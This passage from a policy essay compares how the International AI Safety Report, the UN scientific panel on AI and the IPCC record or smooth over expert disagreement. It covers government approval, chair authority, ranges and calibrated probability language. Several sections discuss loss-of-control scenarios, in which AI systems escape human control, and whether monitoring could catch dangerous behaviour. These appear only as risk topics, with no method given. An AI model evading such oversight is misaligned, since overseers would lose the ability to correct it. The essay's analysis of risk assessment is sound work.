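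The Singapore document and the UN report both cover biological weapons, which allows a rough comparison. They describe the open question similarly. The UN panel says that the extent of the risk from AI-assisted misuse remains poorly understood, and the Singapore document calls for studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Their findings sound different. Casper and Mindermann write that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks related to misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. The UN panel writes more cautiously that AI is progressively lowering the level of expertise needed. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a minister would probably find Casper and Mindermann's more frightening.

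This is weak evidence that research questions are easier to agree on than findings. Some people worked on more than one of these documents, which would make them more alike, and the UN panel also agreed on many findings in a short time. A better test would be to have the same experts judge a set of findings and a set of research questions, and to count the objections to each.

The advantage would also shrink if the contributors had to choose between questions. The 2026 edition covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents, open-weight models and loss of control, among other things. Because a list of priorities can always grow, a contributor who cares mainly about child safety has little reason to object to a paragraph on loss of control. If the same people had to divide $100 million between these topics, they would have to argue about which risks are larger,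 which would bring back the disputes over findings that the list avoids.

The document makes claims as well as listing questions. It states that open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, a range wide enough to satisfy people with quite different estimates. It also says that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. This comes close to a policy recommendation, and some of the companies whose staff contributed might well resist it if a government tried to make it law.

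### Comments that nobody else can read

Publishing the reviewers' comments would probably be the most useful reform for the Safety Report. The acknowledgements list OpenAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as reviewers of the draft, but do not show what either asked for or whether the writers agreed. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether the writers softened a sentence about a company's models because of the evidence or because the company persuaded them to.

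The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments. A critic who suspects that the authors ignored an objection can look up their reply. Knowing that someone may check also gives the authors a reason to reply well.

Answering this many comments takes a lot of time, and AI report writers have only months, compared with years for the IPCC. They could start by briefly explaining why they rejected comments on the main findings. Readers would learn more about the disagreements from a few dozen of these explanations than from another page of names.

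Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations, the evidence it received and its responses to expert feedback. This might conflict with confidentiality, which the panel treats as a protection. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents because governments and companies have enormous stakes in its findings. A scientist may speak more freely when an employer or government cannot find out who said what. The panel could meet much of Tucker and colleagues' request by releasing the objections and replies without names after the report is out.

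A comment log would not help people who lack the time to comment. The main text of the 2026 Safety Report is about 150 pages long. A large AI company can give each chapter to a specialist, while a small organisation may have one person who reads the draft in the evening. Countries also differ in how many experts they can draw on. Australia's adviser, Liming Zhu, works at its national science agency, and four Australian organisations also contributed, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). A government with few AI researchers may have only its nominee.

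In this respect the UN panel's process is fairer in principle, because all 40 members have the same rights and support staff help with the writing. But members who can attend three meetings a week have more influence than those who can't, and the short deadline widens this gap. A longer comment period and paying reviewers from poorer countries would help in both processes.

### The case for a strong chair

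The main advantages of Bengio's authority over the Safety Report are speed and independence from governments. A chair can end an argument when nobody is offering new evidence, and can add a late development without reopening the whole text. Since the Bletchley summit, the team has published an interim edition, two full editions and two updates, in less than half the time the IPCC needs for one assessment cycle.

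Governments' nominees can tell the writers that a finding is wrong, and may well be right, but they cannot delete a finding just because it is embarrassing. The 2026 edition came out even though the United States declined to back it. If publication had required every government's consent, the writers would have had to change the text or abandon it.

The report's independence from governments does not extend to its staffing or funding. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. There is no evidence that British officials influenced the findings, but a government that distrusts Britain could reasonably ask who organised the review comments.

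The main argument against a strong chair is that readers have to trust one person's judgement on the questions where experts disagree. Bengio has well-known views on AI risk. At the June briefing, he said he thought the world's collective blind spot was its failure to take the technology's different possible futures seriously. He may be right, and the Safety Report presents a range of scenarios rather than simply adopting the most alarming view. But if he gave slightly more weight to comments that fit his outlook, nobody outside the team could tell.

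Replacing the chair with a committee might not solve this. Committees also have dominant members, and their influence is harder to see because nobody is officially responsible for the result. With a named chair, critics at least know whom to question. A chair can also protect an unpopular finding that a committee would drop to avoid an argument.

The problem is more serious because Bengio also has a leading role in the other two processes, and the texts build on each other. Casper and Mindermann present the Singapore document as a complement to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, one of its own central ideas. A government that finds the same point in all three may think three groups of experts reached it independently, when one group may have taken it from another.

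The Safety Report could keep its speed if Bengio still had the last word but had to publish a short reason whenever he overruled the writers or most of the senior advisers. Appointing a different chair for each edition would also help, since readers could see which conclusions survive a change of leadership.

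## How governments approve a text, sign it or refuse

A government that dislikes a sentence in the Safety Report can ask the writers to change it, but the writers can refuse. In the IPCC, a government can keep a sentence it dislikes out of the summary. IPCC authors have to agree among themselves and then find wording that diplomats from about a hundred countries will accept. Some of those diplomats also negotiate climate treaties, where another country may quote the sentence back at them.

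### From the draft to the gavel

Governments influence an IPCC report long before they approve it. They decide whether the scientists should write it, and they agree on its outline. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* mentions that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage.

After the expert review, approval of the summary for policymakers runs roughly as follows, according to the written procedures of the IPCC (2013) and people who have attended the sessions:

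1. The co-chairs of a working group, which covers one part of the subject, prepare the summary while the authors are still writing the chapters. Experts and governments comment on an early draft, and governments comment again in writing on the final one.
2. The authors then have about two weeks to revise the text, and do most of this work at the venue in the last few days.
3. In the plenary, everyone sees the summary on a screen, one sentence at a time. Delegates propose amendments, and the authors consider whether the chapters support them.
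4. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many are, they go to a contact group in another room, with one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country in charge.
5. When nobody objects any longer, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence turns green on the screen.
6. The full panel of governments accepts the summary. It can note substantial disagreements, but it cannot change the wording.

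Even if each delegation rarely objects, so many delegations together can raise many objections, as can a large panel of experts. Most objections do not lead governments to delete a sentence, however, and De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer.

The authors' main protection is the rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. Its formal backing is quite weak, because under the procedures the chapters' lead authors only "should be consulted". The protection is stronger in practice because, according to De Pryck, delegates can hardly change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism.

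The summary must be consistent with the chapters. The authors can use this rule to stop delegates from adding a sentence that the chapters contradict, but not from deleting one that the chapters support, because the summary is still consistent without it.

The IPCC's principles provide for recording differing views, so one government's objection need not block a sentence. A scientific disagreement belongs in the scientific document itself, and a disagreement about policy or procedure belongs in the report of the session, which is in effect the minutes.

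Delegates seldom use the rule this way. De Pryck writes that they dislike being named in a summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. They can also agree to delete the sentence, which spares everyone embarrassment and leaves readers with no sign of the dispute.

### Berlin, April 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on mitigation, which means limiting climate change. The report was about 2,000 pages long, and its authors had dealt with 38,000 comments. The delegates had five days to approve 30 pages. Two of the authors published accounts of that week: the moral philosopher John Broome, in *At the IPCC*, and the economist Robert Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*

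The draft contained figures that divided countries into four income groups. Emissions from the richest countries had started to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply over the previous decade. Broome points out that this helps explain why global emissions were growing faster despite the anxiety about climate change.

It was also awkward for the negotiations on a new climate agreement, due in Paris the following year. UN climate talks used only two categories, developed and developing, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol required only developed countries to cut emissions by set amounts. Many rich countries wanted to end this division because of growth in China and elsewhere. Diego Pacheco, the head of Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries feared that graphs with four groups would help industrialised countries, which they hold responsible for climate change,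 to change the terms of the debate (Business Insider, *We're Probably Doomed On Climate Because Developed Countries Can't Stop Sniping*).

Governments' written comments on the final draft had already shown the authors where countries disagreed. *Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) shows that developed countries generally wanted more about present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted more about historical ones. In comments the IPCC later published, China called the grouping of countries by income potentially misleading, because countries move between groups as they get richer.

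This objection is partly scientific. If a country that emits 5 units a year moves from the lower-middle to the upper-middle income group, the upper-middle group's emissions rise by 5 units even though no country has emitted more. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each country in the same group throughout. But several of the governments that objected in Berlin said that fixed groups would also distort the results, so it is hard to see what income grouping they would have accepted. Bolivia was more candid, and wrote that the classification might suit scientific results but not policymaking.

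On the last night, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting every figure that used income groups. The authors offered to replace them with references to the same figures in the full report, but Saudi Arabia objected to those too. The Netherlands then proposed a footnote that would record its objection to deleting the references and list the figures. Broome thought this "a lovely idea", but the proposal failed.

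At 4.15 a.m. the chair called a break. Brazil then proposed attaching a note to each chapter that mentioned income groups, saying that the groups were scientifically relevant but not necessarily relevant to policy. The IPCC could hardly accept this, since it exists to supply policy-relevant information. In the end Saudi Arabia got everything it wanted on the references. The session ended at 7.30 a.m., after 22 and a half hours with an hour and a half of breaks.

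The IPCC's report of the session (2014) lists reservations about the income groups from 13 delegations, including Saudi Arabia, India, Egypt and Venezuela. Several submitted almost identical statements, though Jordan's was headed "non-acceptance statement" and Malaysia's "acceptance statement". The complaints were about the chapters, which still contained the income groups. The report lists no reservations from governments that had wanted to keep the figures in the summary, such as the Netherlands.

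Besides the country groups, governments cut much of the summary's section on international cooperation, for which Stavins and a co-author were responsible. The plenary reached the section at about ten o'clock on the Friday night. Delegates would not discuss the text in plenary, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to fix it. The group removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. One or two countries were enough to remove some of the sentences.

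Stavins did not blame any particular country or side. Several, and perhaps most, of the delegates in the contact group were climate negotiators, and he thought they had an irreconcilable conflict of interest when they judged research on agreements they had negotiated themselves. In a later post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had not questioned whether the deleted text was scientifically valid.

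### Did the authors agree?

The working group's three co-chairs replied to Stavins in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They admitted that parts of the text had been cut because governments were unlikely to approve them. But they pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the final version, and that the chapters and the longer technical summary still contained the findings.

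The second point is right, and Stavins and Broome also make it. The chapters may have changed somewhat, because the procedures let authors adjust them after approval to match the summary, and the panel in Berlin noted some such changes. But the full report still included the income groups.

The authors' agreement is a weaker defence. Stavins later said he gave in because he believed governments would otherwise have approved nothing. An author in that position agrees that the shorter text is better than none, but may not think it is a good summary.

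Authors still have some power. Broome's group spent three and a half days negotiating one page on ethics. One delegate warned them privately that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. They replied that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could say what they liked to the press, and that the IPCC had been making much of its new interest in ethics. The section survived, in Broome's words "mauled" but "not entirely empty". The threat worked because deleting the section would have embarrassed the governments more than deleting a few emissions figures at four in the morning did.

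The report's authors disagreed about what to do next, and in July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on it. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes David Victor and his co-authors complaining that a few countries can block findings that many scientists have spent years checking. Victor doubted that anyone could fix this. He told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are very bad at politically difficult topics, and suggested that the public look to national assessments instead.

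Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, rejected the joke that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he compares scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route. But the dispute in Berlin was over what the summary should include, which in his comparison is the scientists' job.

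### What governments get to own

In the third article, *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) defend the approval process. They argue that approval gives governments some ownership of the summary, and that shielding the text from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. Without approval, the IPCC's work would be one technical report among many.

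Governments' ownership of a report matters most in later negotiations, because a delegate who has approved the text line by line cannot easily dismiss a sentence in it as one scientist's opinion a year later. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, relied on this in 2009 when he told a UN summit that "your own governments" had approved the report and so had full ownership of its contents. Campaigners use the approved summaries as evidence in court for much the same reason.

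How much approval binds a government is less clear. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the same report. They had accepted every line of the summary but did not want anyone to use it to call for stronger action.

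Some governments also have more influence over the text than others. A delegation needs technical staff to argue about a summary of thousands of pages. In a small IPCC survey that Hughes cites, six of 19 developing and transition countries had done no government review of any part of two earlier assessments, compared with one in eight developed countries. Delegates also need to be able to stay until the end. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes a 2023 session that ran two full days over, by which time many delegates, especially from developing countries, had gone home.

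Government approval has benefited the IPCC, but it takes a lot of time. In late 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the next reports should come out. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that some wanted them ready for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read them before approval. Both sides said they were trying to include developing countries.

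### Two-thirds instead of everyone

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's plan for the UN panel was meant to keep some of this ownership without giving each government a veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that independent experts write the annual report and an advisory council of 40 member states approve it. Any member state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require the votes of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. Final approval would require the same majority if the council could not reach consensus.

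The IPCC usually drops a sentence when governments cannot agree on it. Under the Oxford plan, the experts' sentence would stay unless 27 states voted to change it, and the objectors would get a footnote. Morse and colleagues compare this to the reservations that countries attach to treaties. They chose this two-thirds threshold because the General Assembly uses it for important questions, and because an annual report on a fast-moving technology cannot wait for everyone to agree.

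If the Berlin meeting had worked this way, the result would probably have been different. A two-thirds majority of 107 delegations is 72, and only 13 put their reservations about income groups on record. If no others had voted with them, the figures would have stayed, with up to 13 footnotes.

However, more governments might well have joined them in a vote. The bloc of developing countries at the UN has 134 members, about 69% of UN member states, so if it voted together it could change any sentence with a two-thirds majority. The Oxford rule protects a finding from a lone objector such as Saudi Arabia but not from a large, united bloc. On AI, this would matter most for findings that divide rich and poor countries, such as whether publishing model weights does more good than harm.

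Another weakness of the plan is that it does not say what would happen to the report if fourteen states withheld final approval. It also calls for the experts to reach consensus on the annual report, so a single expert could hold up the text even though a single government could not.

Member states adopted none of this. Resolution 79/325 gives governments no formal chance to change the text, which the panel's own members sign off. The panel is therefore faster and more independent than it would be under the IPCC's procedures or the Oxford plan, but no government has accepted any of its findings. The 117 governments that voted for the panel in February 2026 approved its list of members, months before there was a report.

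### The United States and the Safety Report

The Safety Report has no approval session either, but governments can publicly back it or decline to. The 2025 edition carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. In 2026 the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final text, which Bengio confirmed when the report came out in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including the United Kingdom, China and the European Union.

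The American government has not explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The government may have disliked something in the report, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and it voted against the membership of the UN panel that February.

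The United States endorsed the declaration at India's AI summit later that month. In June it hosted a meeting where it and 34 other countries signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. It was still willing to sign international texts on AI when they suited its policy, so general withdrawal is not the whole explanation. This makes it more plausible that it objected to the report's subject or emphasis, but we can't tell from this which sentence, if any, American officials disliked.

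Bengio's public response to the loss of American support was mild: he said that the more consensus there is around the world, the better. The loss was largely symbolic because the report did not depend on that support. But most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, and its officials are best placed to act on the report's findings about those developers.

In an IPCC plenary, the United States could have withheld its agreement until the other delegations cut whatever it disliked, and then added a note to the minutes, as it did in 2018. With the Safety Report, it could only comment on the text and refuse to support it. It did refuse, but its comments may still have changed the text.

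### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have more control over summit declarations because they write these themselves. Three of the summits since 2023 ended with a declaration for all participating countries to sign.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, plus the EU and the African Union | More than 80 countries, plus international organisations |
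| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Severe risks | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | General language on safety and trust | General language on secure and trustworthy AI |
| Main follow-up | Shared research on risks, further summits | Public-interest AI, energy use, effects on work | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills and shared tools |

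None of these texts is legally binding. As the number of countries signing roughly tripled, the language on severe risks became vaguer, which is what one would expect if every additional signatory made the text harder to agree. The Seoul summit in May 2024 also fits this pattern. 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed there to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, which was more specific than anything in the later declarations.

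Four summits are weak evidence of a pattern, and the hosts had different aims. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France wanted to discuss investment, open models and the environment, and India wanted to discuss development. A declaration with little on catastrophe but a good deal on access to computing power is weaker only to a reader who cares more about catastrophe. A health ministry that wanted a medical assistant in a local language might consider it the strongest of the three.

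The Paris declaration had twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration but lost two of the most important ones, Britain and the United States, which seem to have wanted opposite things. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. No single amendment would have satisfied both. The drafters could have added more on security for Britain, but some of the other 60 signatories might then have refused to sign.

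The United States and the United Kingdom signed the New Delhi declaration, as did about 20 other countries that had not signed in Paris. The declaration lists mostly voluntary initiatives, which probably made it easier to sign, but the United States may also have preferred India's emphasis on adoption and growth.

Fewer governments sign agreements that commit them to more. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. No Western country signed. Joining an organisation is a larger step than endorsing a declaration, but many governments must also have considered who would run it.

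### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July, was the first international forum on AI open to all 193 UN member states, which could take part together with companies, academics and civil society. It produced no declaration like those of the summits. Delegates made statements in plenary sessions on opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The UN panel presented its report, and Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030, but delegates did not have to vote on the report or the proposals.

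The General Assembly designed the Dialogue as a place for discussion, with the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, summing up at the end. A negotiated text would also have been very hard to produce in two days. More than 1,500 written submissions from the previous six months showed a basic disagreement about priorities. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States had called the exercise an overreach, and sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

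A summary by co-chairs avoids the problems of Berlin because governments are not asked to accept it, so no country needs to block a sentence. For the same reason, nobody can later hold a government to it. Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting later in July at which policy specialists gave the Dialogue mixed reviews. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would follow from it.

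The panel's members serve three-year terms, but the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless member states extend the Dialogue, the experts could still be writing reports after the forum created to discuss them has stopped meeting.

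## How the wording records or hides disagreement

The UN panel's members could publish without agreeing on the issues, as long as they agreed on the wording. Writers have many ways to get people with opposite views to accept the same sentence. They can attribute each view to "some experts", give a range wide enough to include everyone's view, describe several possible futures, or report that evidence is lacking. They can also define a term so broadly that the dispute disappears, or leave the subject out. A disclaimer at the front covers any remaining disagreement. Readers can learn a good deal about who disagrees and why from some of these devices, but almost nothing from others.

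### One objector from Ireland

The most direct way to record disagreement is to print the objector's name, as the UK government's 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report did on a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat had sent a near-final draft to the Expert Advisory Panel and tried to reach consensus. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted. The page gives the views of only one of the 32 members, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

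Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and policymakers might then take less notice. Seoighe also wanted future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, cover regulation as well as technical fixes, and discuss human rights assessments, whose absence Seoighe called a significant omission.

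The page contains no reply. In a note just before it, Bengio promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, and invited evidence from companies, which he had excluded from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He did not mention human rights. Two years later, the UN panel largely met Seoighe's requests. Its report has a chapter on human rights, information and democracy and recommends human rights impact assessments. The 2026 Safety Report leaves human rights to other assessments.

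Neither objection disputes a scientific finding. Yet in the conclusion, three pages earlier, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The page does not record those disagreements, probably because only the governments' nominees could use it, and not the 16 writers and the senior advisers, who presumably argued more about the science. A nominee who used it would also appear by name and country in a British government publication, and most people would rather avoid that over a technical point.

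The 2026 edition has no "Differing views" page. Instead, Bengio and colleagues describe the contributors as a group, saying that they differ on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, but that "there is a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. These are that AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that risk management is improving but insufficient.

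These findings are all about the direction of change, but contributors disagree about its speed and size. A contributor who thinks safeguards need modest repairs and one who expects them to fail completely can both accept "improving but insufficient". A minister deciding how much to spend on safeguards would need to know which of them is right, or at least how many contributors hold each view.

The 2026 statement covers the scientific disputes that the 2024 page missed, but it names nobody for readers to ask about the convergence. Readers of the 2024 page could have asked Seoighe what was wrong with the tone. An edition could easily both describe the scientific disputes and name the people who object.

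### "Some experts"

In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts consider such scenarios implausible". Others think them likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe they could be.

The phrase is vague, but the section around it is fairly informative. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four against it. They explain that sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They also trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

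A reader still cannot tell how many experts hold each view. Six citations for the worried view and four against it do not mean that 60% of experts are worried, since worried experts may write more about the subject. The reader also does not learn which side the report's own contributors take, unless they wrote one of the cited works.

The two groups may also be closer than the sentence suggests. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, who gave the scenario a 0.12% chance, could call it implausible and still want a cheap precaution against it.

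The United Nations panel uses the phrase "some experts" less carefully in a passage on elections. It describes robocalls that used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state, and the annulment of Romania's presidential election, in which a social media platform's role is one of several contested factors. The panel then writes that "some experts" associate recent examples with AI-enabled interference and others contest this, without identifying anyone in either group or giving their reasons. The sentence ends by suggesting that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern", which favours the first group without explanation.

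### Ranges

A wide range may reflect uncertain measurement and no disagreement at all, although it often looks like a compromise between optimists and pessimists. Bengio and colleagues write that training methods should use computing power "two to six times more efficiently each year". This range is mostly measurement uncertainty, because the research behind it suggests a threefold improvement each year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold.

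The range is much wider than it looks because the yearly gains multiply. After four years, a model would need 16 times less computing power for the same performance at the bottom of the range, 81 times less at the central estimate and 1,296 times less at the top. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper bound could mean 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. That seems to be a mistake, since it fits yearly gains of about 1.8 to 3.2 times, which are below the upper bound.

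The UN panel's summary includes another range, that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled "every four to seven months". A chart nearly 20 pages later shows that the doubling time was 6.6 months over the longer period and has been about 4.6 months since October 2024, so the range mainly describes a trend that sped up. After two more years, tasks would be 64 times as long at the faster end of the range and about 11 times as long at the slower end.

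The range of forecasts for economic growth comes from forecasters who disagree. The panel writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". In the lowest estimates, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and in intermediate ones it raises output by 5% to 7%. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. That gain is around a thousand times the lowest estimate, so "an order of magnitude" describes only the gap between the lowest and intermediate estimates.

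Even so, this is the panel's best account of a dispute. The panel cites each forecast and explains that the forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, whether it creates new tasks and how easily it can replace people. But the numbers are harder to compare than they should be, because the main text describes a median forecast of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while the footnote describes the same figure as total productivity growth.

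### Four futures for 2030

Bengio and colleagues handle the pace of progress with four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the OECD. Each has a historical analogue.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with substantial help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 500 knots |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotics, after the discoveries of the 1940s to 1960s |
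| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long digital tasks | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios show clearly why people disagree. Progress might stall because investors withdraw or larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile gains, or it might accelerate because AI increasingly helps to build AI. Someone who expects a slowdown can read the fourth scenario and see what would have to happen for them to be wrong.

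Bengio and colleagues call all four trajectories plausible but attach no probabilities to them, writing that "there is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". "Plausible" has no agreed lower limit, so it fits a 2% chance of acceleration as well as a 60% one.

Events can still make a scenario look less plausible. In the first scenario, rapid gains stop after 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on the FrontierMath test, and five months later the UN panel reported a leading score of 88%. AI could still plateau before 2030, but at a higher level than in the scenario.

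The 2026 edition also uses numerical forecasts from outside groups. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI research could speed up enough to fit six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts were already at 20%.

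Readers can tell from these few numbers how large the disagreement is, which groups are on each side and what evidence might reduce it. The numbers come from a pilot study and describe disagreement among the forecasters, not among the hundred or so people who contributed to the Safety Report. The report's writers could have asked their own contributors the same question and published the answers anonymously.

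### Calibrated language

Words such as "plausible" and "likely" would be more useful if they had fixed meanings. The IPCC uses calibrated language, in which each of seven verbal labels for probability has a numerical range. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

The UN panel gives no such scale, and the 2026 Safety Report's glossary does not define "likely" or "plausible". Bengio and colleagues write, for example, that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Without a scale, people understand such words very differently. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Two experts could therefore agree that a catastrophe is unlikely even though one thinks it is ten times as probable as the other does.

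A scale in an appendix is not enough, because readers tend to ignore it. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print a numerical range beside each probability word. "Likely" might have a default range of 60% to 85%, which authors could narrow to 65% to 75% where the data were good enough.

Budescu, a psychologist, and colleagues had tested this idea on members of the public, in 25 samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages. People who saw only the words gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers brought readers closer to the IPCC's meaning and helped them tell the terms apart, and this pattern was very stable across the samples. According to Fordham University, the numbers doubled how often readers' interpretations of the most extreme words matched the guidelines.

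Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that because most readers interpret the terms conservatively, "the message of the IPCC would be diluted". This habit makes people underestimate strong findings about the climate, but it could often make them overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Many experts give the worst AI outcomes low probabilities, and a reader who sees "very unlikely" may imagine something well above 10%.

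Calibrated language also does little to reveal disagreement, because a label based on an average hides the spread of estimates. A panel could call a statement "likely" if all its members put it at 70%, or if half put it at 50% and half at 90%. The IPCC has a separate confidence scale that takes account of how far the experts and the evidence agree. An AI panel could get much of the benefit of such a scale by printing the range of its members' estimates next to the label.

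### The UN panel's mandate to document disagreement

The UN panel says its mandate is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". These are disagreements among scientists in general, so the panel can document them without revealing how its own members are divided. In practice, its treatment of disputes varies a lot by subject.

| Subject | What the panel writes | Rival findings or views |
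|---|---|---|
| Jobs for young workers | Employment fell in the United States and hardly changed in Denmark | Yes, with a source for each |
| Economic growth | Forecasts differ widely | Yes, with sources and assumptions |
| AI in elections | Some experts see interference and others contest this | Yes, but without names or reasons |
| Biological and chemical misuse | The extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | None, only missing evidence |
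| Environment | Standard measurements are lacking | None, only missing evidence |
| Rules and standards for AI | Evidence that they work is "thin" | None, only missing evidence |
| Loss of control | The risk grows as AI agents become more autonomous | None, and no mention of missing evidence on how likely it is |

The panel records disagreement best on economics, perhaps because economists publish numbers that visibly conflict. It also lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions": productivity, jobs, biological and chemical misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and effects on individuals and society. In that list, it explains why experts reach different answers only for productivity. For the other six areas, it mostly describes what researchers have not yet measured or understood.

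A gap in the evidence is different from a disagreement among experts. If nobody has measured how much water AI uses from chip factory to scrapyard, experts may not know. On biological weapons, however, many experts hold firm and opposite views about what the panel calls poorly understood. One may think AI has already made an engineered pandemic much more likely, while another thinks would-be attackers still lack the materials and laboratory skill. Both can accept "poorly understood", and a reader would not learn that they disagree. Bengio and colleagues are a little more helpful because they write that it is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold attackers back, which at least lets a reader see what the argument is about.

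The UN panel does not mention that experts disagree about loss of control. It writes that as systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and it leaves the subject out of its list of gaps. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written in a report that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly" and that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks. The panel cites that report repeatedly and Bengio co-chairs the panel, so it can hardly have been unaware of the disagreement.

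Everyone may well have found the sentence acceptable, because it describes only the direction of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still agree that it grows when agents have more autonomy. But a minister who reads only the UN report will not learn that some experts find these scenarios implausible. Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the panel smoothed over disagreements is largely right on this subject, though it is largely wrong on economics.

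### What counts as AI

A panel has to agree on a definition of AI before it can agree on what AI does. The UN panel defines AI systems as machines that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". These systems use the information they receive to work out how to produce a forecast, a piece of text or a decision, more or less independently of people.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier official definitions and finds that references to the people who build AI have gradually disappeared.

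| Definition | Objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
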